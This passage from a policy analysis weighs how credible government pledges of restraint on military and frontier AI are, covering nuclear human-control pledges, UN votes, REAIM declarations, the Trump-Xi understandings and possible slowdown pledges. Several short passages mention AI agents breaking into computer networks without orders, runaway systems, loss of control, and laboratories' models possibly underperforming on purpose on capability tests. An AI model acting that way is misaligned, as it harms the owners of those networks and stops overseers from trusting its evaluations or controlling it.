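| Russia | 2026 | The nuclear field generally, where human judgment plays "a decisive role" |
| United States | May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions, in all cases |

The most important word in the 2022 wording is "informing". Suppose an AI system reports from satellite data that forty missiles are incoming and recommends a response, and a president with six minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This satisfies the wording that Biden and Xi used, because the president made the decision. The 2022 wording also requires human involvement in producing the warning, if the warning was critical to informing the decision.

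The longer wording is still hard to test because none of the pledges sets a minimum level of human involvement. An officer who glances at a screen and presses a key is involved in some sense. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice.

China's decisions fit this difference. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a conference document in Seoul that repeated the 2022 text, including "informing". Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence. He may have objected to the broader commitment, or preferred a text China had negotiated with Washington to one from a conference hosted by American allies.

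### Why the nuclear pledge divides audiences least

A rival has nothing to fear from the pledge if it believes it, because a machine's mistake could destroy both countries. Allies keep their protection, since a president can still order retaliation, and those who worry about a reckless protector may feel safer. Generals keep their authority. Companies can still sell software for early warning and planning, because none of these pledges bans AI from either. In the two-audience model, this is close to full communication, where the sender has no reason to hide the truth from anyone. A limit on AI in conventional targeting is much more divisive, because allies, commanders and suppliers could all lose from it.

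States without nuclear weapons are the least satisfied audience. A promise that a human will decide when to launch can sound to them like a claim that launching is acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) told the UN that it supported human control, but "not as a license for any use or threat of use". According to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control on 4 December 2026, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend.

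The usual objection to the nuclear pledge is that it's easy to make because it gives up nothing. No president wants to hand the launch decision to software, so a government would leave that decision to humans even without the pledge.

Automatic retaliation has a military purpose, so the objection isn't quite right. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch, so even Perimeter would probably satisfy the November 2024 wording. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could want to remove those officers from the process as well.

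Few governments would accept the risk, though. Suppose full automation raised the chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 80 to 95 per cent, but carried a 1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be almost 10 per cent. A state would make that trade only if it thought a surprise attack very likely.

The pledge therefore reveals little about who is sincere. Suppose outsiders think a government is 80 per cent likely to want humans in charge, and expect it to make the pledge 99 per cent of the time if it does and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Hearing the pledge raises their estimate to 81 per cent, while a refusal lowers it to 29 per cent. Outsiders learn more from a refusal because the pledge is so easy to make, which is a good reason for Dean to have asked for it in public. But a government might also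 withhold an easy pledge to get something in return, and outsiders who ignored that possibility would read too much into a refusal.

Pledges that are easy to make can also help people inside the government. An American officer who opposes automating some part of the launch process can cite the act of Congress. A promise that survives a change of president is also better evidence of what a country will do than one made by a single leader. The Trump administration repeated the 2022 commitment in May 2026, although it had abandoned much of the rest of Biden's AI policy.

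### How the pledging states voted

In 2025 Mexico put the nuclear pledge to a harder test in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. It drafted a resolution on AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both the French and British policy and the statement by Biden and Xi. States that voted for it demanded human control and oversight of these systems. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put human control into practice, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they were doing so, "without prejudice to national security".

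The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution on human control, including those that had already promised such control.

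The three Western powers gave their reasons jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence repeated their own pledge of human control. They also addressed several other audiences in the same statement. They defended American protection of allies, in response to another resolution's suggestion that such arrangements hasten nuclear decisions, and criticised an unnamed nuclear state, evidently China, for an opaque build-up.

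The complaint about benefits had some basis, since the resolution mentioned benefits only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk. But Switzerland made a similar complaint and still voted in favour, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition for the resolution in order to win wider agreement, and that the nuclear states still did not support it.

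Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear states had done so among themselves. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more risks and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, say China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states. They suspect the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about how they should behave.

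The voting pattern supports that suspicion. The United States had a general objection to UN involvement in AI, but Britain and France did not. On the same day, the Assembly approved a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither Britain nor France opposed it or abstained. They seem to have been willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the discussion excluded their nuclear doctrine.

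The vote also shows that the objection that the pledge gives up nothing is strong for the final decision to launch, which no government wanted to automate, but weaker for the earlier steps. In those steps, AI could sort warnings faster than people can, and the pledging states themselves wanted credit for its benefits. They were willing to promise human involvement there, but would not support a text that urged them to explain what the promise meant in practice. They could have had honest reasons, since publishing how a country processes warnings might help an enemy fool its sensors, but a rival still has to look in those details for evidence of restraint.

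Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained. Its delegate praised Mexico's efforts and said the risks of AI had to be balanced against its opportunities. The United States made a similar argument and voted no. Japan evidently didn't regard human control itself as a threat to its security. It may have been more wary of openly contradicting the United States on a nuclear question, though its delegate did not say so.

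### Conventional forces

For a time, many states signed declarations about AI in conventional forces, even though these cover weapons that armies use every day. They signed because the texts committed them to little. Most of the declarations came out of Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a conference series that the Netherlands started with South Korea in 2023.

| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
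|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | India and Israel; the Dutch had not invited Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration | November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024, mostly American allies and partners | China, Russia and India |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 60, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | China |
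| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea | The United States and China |

The US State Department published the first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague conference, then revised it with other governments before they endorsed it that November. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to review weapons for legality, test systems rigorously, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

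Almost nobody loses if everyone believes such a declaration. Allies gain a common standard that helps their forces work together, and Pentagon policy already required American suppliers to meet much of it. But an insincere government could sign as easily as a sincere one. Much of the wording, such as the request that personnel exercise "appropriate care", has the same weakness as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. An outsider could check whether a state has a training course or a legal review, but not whether either has ever stopped a weapon.

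The first version also contained the 2022 nuclear pledge. The revised version left it out, though the United States, Britain and France all kept to the pledge elsewhere. Most of the states the Americans hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons and so had nothing to promise on the subject.

States stayed out for different reasons. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called in February 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and many of them must have seen a voluntary American text as a substitute. In December 2024 comments to the UN, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control over weapons an important constraint but opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition. Drafters should take that complaint seriously, even though it also suits a government that doesn't want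 limits.

China signed the text in The Hague, which was the vaguest, but not the more detailed document in Seoul, which Future of Life Institute (2025) notes had the support of three of the five permanent members of the Security Council. It gave little public explanation. As in its 2018 proposal for a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, China supported the idea of limits but avoided commitments that would restrict its forces.

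The United States changed its position more sharply. It supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and said the resolution risked leading to central control over American "warfighters", a word chosen for listeners at home. It called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. It did not mention the Political Declaration, which the United States had spent two years persuading other countries to endorse.

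The delegation also said it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, yet three months later the United States declined to sign in A Coruña, so an objection to the UN can't explain that refusal. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments there as being in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

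Several of America's closest allies signed the A Coruña declaration even though the United States did not, which is the summit's most useful evidence for a drafter. They probably would not have signed if allies generally feared restraint on military AI. Because the text was mild, their signatures are weak evidence of how they would react to an American promise to give up a system that protects them. But they do suggest that a general commitment to human control, of the kind the United States used to promote, would not by itself frighten Britain or South Korea.

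### The Shenzhen understanding

The most recent declaration has the most ambitious content and the weakest text. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC about their understanding on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne carried his words, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He described the understanding in three ways:

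- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ in scope. The first would cover a drone choosing whom to attack. The second would cover only major actions, however each side defined them. The third would cover only the launch, so a general who ordered an offensive and left every later decision to software would comply. A commander who wanted to obey Bessent would not know which version to follow.

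The Chinese account contains none of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's own proposal, and he did not mention weapons or military decisions. The agreement in this account was to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese version adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence, which sounds more like trade than arms control.

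Xi's sentence largely repeated what he had said at the White House on 24 September, when, according to the Chinese readout, he called for keeping AI technology under human control and preventing its misuse. China Military Online, the armed forces' news site, republished the Shenzhen readout in full, so officers who relied on the site learned of no limit on their own systems, though their superiors may have told them more in private.

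As of 5 December, Beijing does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's version. It responded faster in September to another of his announcements, a formal AI channel that would include a hotline for safety incidents. Beijing Daily reported that a *New York Times* reporter asked the foreign ministry about the channel on 24 September. Four days later, according to the Chinese portal Sina, spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of the AI dialogue mechanism that both sides had agreed to establish. Bessent had therefore been at least partly right about the channel, and Beijing had shown that it was willing to confirm an AI agreement when it wanted to.

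The significance of the silence depends on what else could explain it. Suppose an outsider first thought it 60 per cent likely that Xi had agreed to a limit on military AI. If he had, there might still be a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would keep quiet for two weeks, perhaps to settle the details with its generals. If he hadn't, the chance might be 90 per cent, because Beijing would want to avoid embarrassing Trump before the two leaders' next meeting. The silence would then lower the outsider's estimate to about 45 per cent. On these figures, the outsider should neither rely on the understanding nor dismiss it.

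In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence about one decision, and both governments published it. In Shenzhen, by contrast, the American version came from the Treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

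### What Washington told other audiences that week

In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On the Monday before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers could rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military use was unrelated to this competition.

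His position is consistent, because a country can race to build the best models and still require a human to order an attack. Nuclear powers similarly improve their missiles while promising that a person will decide whether to fire them. The position also suits American audiences, since laboratories and legislators who want to stay ahead of China have no reason to oppose a promise that doesn't limit the development of models.

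China's leaders can learn almost nothing from the chip controls about whether the promise was sincere, because an American government would want to keep advanced chips from a rival whether or not it meant the promise. But if they mainly fear that the United States will build AI that they can't match, a promise about who orders an attack does little to calm them, and news of tighter controls in the same week makes that fear worse.

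On 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, El Imparcial's *La ONU negocia a contrarreloj en Ginebra* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had blocked a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and that opposition had prevented formal negotiations from starting at a five-day meeting in Geneva. The United States was thus telling one audience that it had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and another that it would not negotiate rules on the subject.

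A sincere government could reach an understanding with China and still oppose a treaty. It may distrust treaties that Russia would sign and ignore, or it may prefer to deal with China alone. But an insincere government would certainly have done the same, because the understanding required no concessions and a treaty might have forced it to give up weapons. Other states also had reason to compare the announcement with the Pentagon's conduct at home, where it had punished Anthropic for insisting on a contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons.

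The understanding does poorly on the checklist. Hardly anyone loses if people believe it, because hardly anyone would have to change what they do. An insincere government could announce it, its wording is too loose to test, the two governments' versions don't match, and neither has attached a penalty for breaking it. Japan was relieved that the Shenzhen meetings had decided "nothing major", and that description may also fit this part of the meetings.

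### A sentence for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them an early chance to turn the understanding into a declaration. As an easy first improvement, both governments could publish the same sentence on the same day, in English and Chinese, through their defence ministries.

Choosing the sentence is harder. A drafter might start with a promise that neither country's forces will attack the other's forces or territory unless a human commander has ordered it. Officials in Tokyo would notice that this leaves out attacks on Japan. The problem would be worse for Taipei, because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would say the promise didn't apply there. Adding a list of protected places would force the two governments to argue about sovereignty before they could say anything about AI.

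A limit without geography avoids that argument:

> Our forces will not begin an attack with any AI system unless a human commander has ordered that attack and recorded the order. This does not apply to defence against incoming missiles and drones.

This is weaker than the earlier draft declaration, in which an officer approved every person selected as a target. A single order could still cover a swarm of drones that selects its own targets for an hour. But a government could describe a breach, because after an incident it could ask the other government who gave the order and when. Commanders on both sides would keep the automated defences they need most, and so would Japan. Suppliers would have to make their systems record orders, as many military systems already do.

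The sentence would still prove little about either side's intentions, because a government that meant to cheat could sign it and invent the records afterwards. But it would give both armed forces the same instruction, and each government a specific question to ask if something went wrong. If the governments refused to publish even this much after Bessent had announced more, outsiders could infer a good deal about what the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen.

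## Judge declarations of restraint in frontier AI development

A government can make its commanders order and record every AI attack and still train any model it likes. A promise to hold back the models themselves would affect far more people, because the same general-purpose model can tutor a child, help design a drug, find flaws in a bank's software and plan an air raid. Giving up one targeting system mainly affects the armed forces and a supplier, but every audience has something to lose if a state gives up next year's best model. It would also mean slower medical research, lower returns for investors and weaker cyber defences for allies.

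Cheating would also bring a much greater advantage with AI than with missiles. Hiding ten missiles from inspectors gives a state ten extra missiles, but hiding one successful training run could give it the best model in the world, with thousands of copies working on the next one. An insincere government would therefore have a much stronger motive to deceive its rival. Hiding a training run is also fairly easy. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but nobody outside can tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

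Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition. She thought this made it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together". Their public texts since 2023 largely support her view.

### What governments have promised since 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and noted that national approaches might differ, so no government promised any restraint. The declaration served worried publics by showing them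 that their leaders had noticed the danger. But it put off many trade unions and rights groups, which had complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the people AI already affected.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. China's officials had joined a warning about catastrophe, but China was not in the group that took this first practical step to prevent one.

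The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced a promise closer to restraint, but it came from companies rather than states. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which they would largely set themselves.

The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the focus from catastrophe to access, jobs and energy use. About sixty countries signed the summit statement, including China and India. It suited developing countries that wanted a share of the technology, but put off people who feared dangerous models because it contained little about them. The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A British spokesperson complained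 that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The list of signatures alone does not show whether a government refused because it wanted fewer limits or because it wanted a more serious text.

In July 2025 the United States and China published rival AI plans three days apart. *Winning the Race*, the American plan, promised companies lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres, which appealed to them and to voters who wanted to stay ahead of China. It alienated China by promising tighter enforcement of chip export controls and a campaign against Chinese influence in international bodies. Allies got a mixed message, because the United States offered to sell them American AI but expected them to copy its export controls. The plan included government testing of frontier models for national security risks but set no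 limit on building them.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan served developing countries by offering them help with computing, training and open-source models. It was bound to put off an American administration that had just promised to resist Chinese leadership in AI governance. Its proposal that governments share information about AI risks and threats anticipated the incident channel that China and the United States announced fourteen months later. But the plan set no limits on Chinese laboratories, and a month after publishing it, Beijing told officials that AI agents and smart devices should reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027.

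### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue therefore predated Xi's visit to Washington in September. The main new element of that visit was a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Bessent had pressed for in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

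Ahead of the talks on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. His other remarks that month support this reading, though taken literally the post would be a promise to freeze the technology. Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control".

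Neither remark bound the man who made it. Xi's appeal suited foreign governments that want a responsible great power, but he combined it with a complaint that Americans would have heard as an objection to export controls. China's foreign ministry (2026), in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, records him as saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". Trump's post suited voters and companies that wanted to keep the American lead. His guests at that evening's state dinner included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, although Altman had asked the UN for global standards a day earlier.

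The White House released a fact sheet late the following night, and Beijing published its own list of eight outcomes on 26 September. The table compares the wording on AI, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
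| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Shared label | Both sides will use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The rest of the wording is almost identical, including the aim of exchanging views on "risks and benefits", so the negotiators evidently had a common text. No common text has appeared for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which makes the September agreement much better evidence of what both governments accepted. They accepted little, since neither version repeats Xi's phrase about human control or limits what either country may build.

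Only the White House claimed agreement on the label "superintelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House now uses the term for AI in general, but researchers usually reserve it for a system far more capable than any human. Suppose an ordinary coding agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials reading their own text would expect a call, but a later American administration that used the term more narrowly could argue that the incident did not involve superintelligence.

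Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Beijing's list also included a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication, which could be just as useful because a runaway AI system and a deliberate cyberattack may look the same in the first few hours. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating.

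### What the November follow-up produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

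Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the channel. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day describes no exchange of testing methods and no working channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it. The same report says Trump described talking with Xi about superintelligence without going into a specific definition, which would fit the confusion over the label.

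Officials may have held useful talks privately, and both governments had reasons to avoid a public argument before the leaders met again in December. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, though, the incident channel had two names and, on the public evidence, no announced way to use it.

### The Paris Call and the American testing framework

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

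China could learn very little about American restraint from the Paris Call, because the US government had promised nothing. French and Canadian voters could see that their governments were acting, but the companies that signed still decide when testing is "appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic may also have learned that promises could put them at a disadvantage, since Google and Meta had made none. If the alerts do start, France and Canada could hear about an accident at an American laboratory before China does.

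A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

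Companies could easily conclude that "voluntary" testing is voluntary only as long as the government approves of the outcome. The episode could be more useful to a rival, since foreign governments have good reason to doubt that a president can make private laboratories keep a promise. Washington stopped the use of two leading models for nearly three weeks without a new law, which is some of the best evidence so far that an American declaration of restraint could hold domestically. But the government restricted access to finished models, and nothing in the episode shows that it could stop a company from training a new one.

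In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose details of its framework for testing AI. Days later, Bessent was looking forward to exchanging testing practices with China. If both accounts are right, Beijing could have learned things about the framework that Congress and the public could not, and American legislators who found out would be unlikely to trust the dialogue.

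### A full pause

None of these texts comes close to the most ambitious promise a government could make:

> We will not allow anyone in our country to train a model more capable than those already in use.

A sincere government might gain a great deal from a pause if its rival stopped too, but an insincere one could gain far more by continuing alone while the rival stood still. Losing its allies' confidence would deter it only if that loss mattered more to it than a possibly decisive lead, and few alliances matter that much to a government willing to cheat in this way. It could also regain some of that confidence by showing its allies the secret programme. The rival therefore has no reason to believe a promise to pause on the government's word alone.

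The pledge is no more credible at home. None of the three serious bills before Congress would impose a pause, the president rejects far milder limits, and companies with years of computing contracts would fight one in court. Chinese leaders face less open opposition, but they have told officials to spread AI through the economy as fast as possible. Any government that announced a pause today, however sincerely, would probably be unable to carry it out.

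One advantage of a pause is that people can define a breach as any new model that outperforms the old ones. But to detect a breach before it caused harm, inspectors would have to know what every large data centre was doing.

### A conditional slowdown

A government could promise less and ask for something in return:

> For six months, no company in our country will start a training run above a published size. We will renew this limit if our rival adopts it.

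A state would gain less by cheating under this arrangement than during a pause, because its rival keeps developing its own models and can abandon the arrangement after six months. Allies also lose less, since American models would still improve. Because the sender has less to gain from deceiving its rival, allied alarm is more likely to deter a false declaration.

The promise would also be easier to accept at home, because a reciprocal limit would ease some of the fear that China would pull ahead. But the slowdown would have no legal basis until Congress passed the SAFE AI draft and its measures took effect. Until then, a president who declared the slowdown would need the companies' consent.

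Deciding what to measure is harder. A rule can fairly easily limit the size of a training run, but developers also make progress through better methods, better data and AI systems that carry out research. A government could therefore respect the published limit and still let its laboratories move faster than before. A limit on capabilities would fit the purpose better, but the two governments would have to agree on tests, and each would suspect the other's laboratories of deliberately underperforming on them. Without some check on how companies use their chips for research, the rival would learn only that the sender had given up one way of making progress.

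### A promise to share warnings

The September channel points towards the most modest of the three pledges. A usable version might read:

> If an AI system from our country breaks into or damages computers in yours and nobody ordered it to, we will tell you within 24 hours of finding out. We will name the networks affected. We need not explain how the system works.

A rival can benefit from a promise to report AI accidents without lowering its guard, so it loses little if the sender turns out to be insincere. The sender has its own reason to keep the promise, because the rival could mistake a runaway system for an attack and retaliate. That reason applies only to accidents that cross the border. A government would gain little by telling a rival about an embarrassing failure inside its own laboratory, so both sides would soon ignore a promise to report every serious incident.

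Allies lose no protection, although they would want the same call at the same time. Voters have little to object to. Companies would worry about lawsuits and trade secrets, and the pledge may be most likely to fail with them, since a government can't pass on a warning it never received. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents that Amodei described in September would test the pledge if it reached Chinese computers. Before making the pledge, a government would need to require its laboratories to report such events to it within hours.

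A promise to warn of AI accidents can also go wrong. A state that launched a deliberate cyberattack could blame a malfunctioning model. And once the promise exists, the absence of a warning becomes evidence of an attack. Suppose Beijing detects an intrusion from an American data centre and thinks it 30 per cent likely to be an accident. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and a false one after 20 per cent of attacks. A warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident to 66 per cent, while no warning would lower it to 5 per cent. If no warning came only because nobody had staffed the line, the channel would have made a dangerous misunderstanding more likely. Both governments announced their channel in September without settling who would answer it.

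Of the three, only the promise to share warnings comes close to passing both tests today. But it barely counts as a declaration of restraint, because both countries could keep it fully while continuing to race.

### The case that a leading state could declare a slowdown

A government that fears AI has less to gain from cheating. Suppose it values winning the race at 10 and a disaster at −100. If secretly pressing ahead raises the risk of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, then even an unscrupulous government loses by cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds something similar in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive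 strike makes the outcome worse. Once Root includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation can become possible.

Openness also helps. American laboratories depend on private investors, and a government that bluffed about a slowdown would have to let those investors believe it too. Some would take their money elsewhere. This makes a public statement more believable, because the loss would be serious for a government that secretly wants to speed up and smaller for one that means to slow down. Washington could replace the money with secret public spending, but the sums are so large that Congress would probably notice.

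A leading state can also wait for a time and still be ahead. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, waiting six months would remove only part of the American lead. But that lead is largest in chips and much smaller in models.

### The case against

Almost all of this depends on the rival believing that the sender is afraid. A president who tells voters that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president also tells Beijing that he sees little danger in continuing. If he declared a slowdown the next month, Chinese analysts would look for another motive and find one in the American lead. China's party leadership might find it slightly easier to appear frightened, because the party's main journal has warned of an intelligence explosion, but American officials could answer that the journal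 does not decide what Chinese laboratories build.

Fear may also lead to a different kind of cooperation. In Root's model, shared risk supports non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous systems away from others. Two governments could agree on that and still compete with each other as hard as they can.

Public model releases are the easiest evidence for outsiders to see, but also the least useful. A rival can track how often American companies release new models and test each one, but it cannot observe the models that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers. Those internal models matter most if AI is now speeding up the development of its successors. Releases could slow while internal progress sped up. Investors' reactions would not reveal this either, as long as companies told them privately that the work was continuing.

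A sincere American government would also have trouble reassuring both its own supporters and Beijing. To persuade legislators and allies to accept a slowdown, it would probably have to keep or tighten the controls on chips, so that China could not catch up in the meantime. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. To Beijing, a slowdown with tighter controls would look like an attempt to preserve the American lead with less effort. Relaxing the controls would be far more convincing to Beijing but would alarm Tokyo, Taipei and most of Congress.

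As of December 2026, the case against believing a US declaration of restraint is stronger than the case for it. The investors' reaction gives a bluffing government some reason to be honest, but a rival that expects to fall permanently behind if it guesses wrong needs much more certainty. An American slowdown would start to look credible if Congress gave the government power over the training of models as well as their release, inspectors could see how companies used their chips for internal research, and the president had already done himself some political harm by telling American voters that he thought the danger was real.
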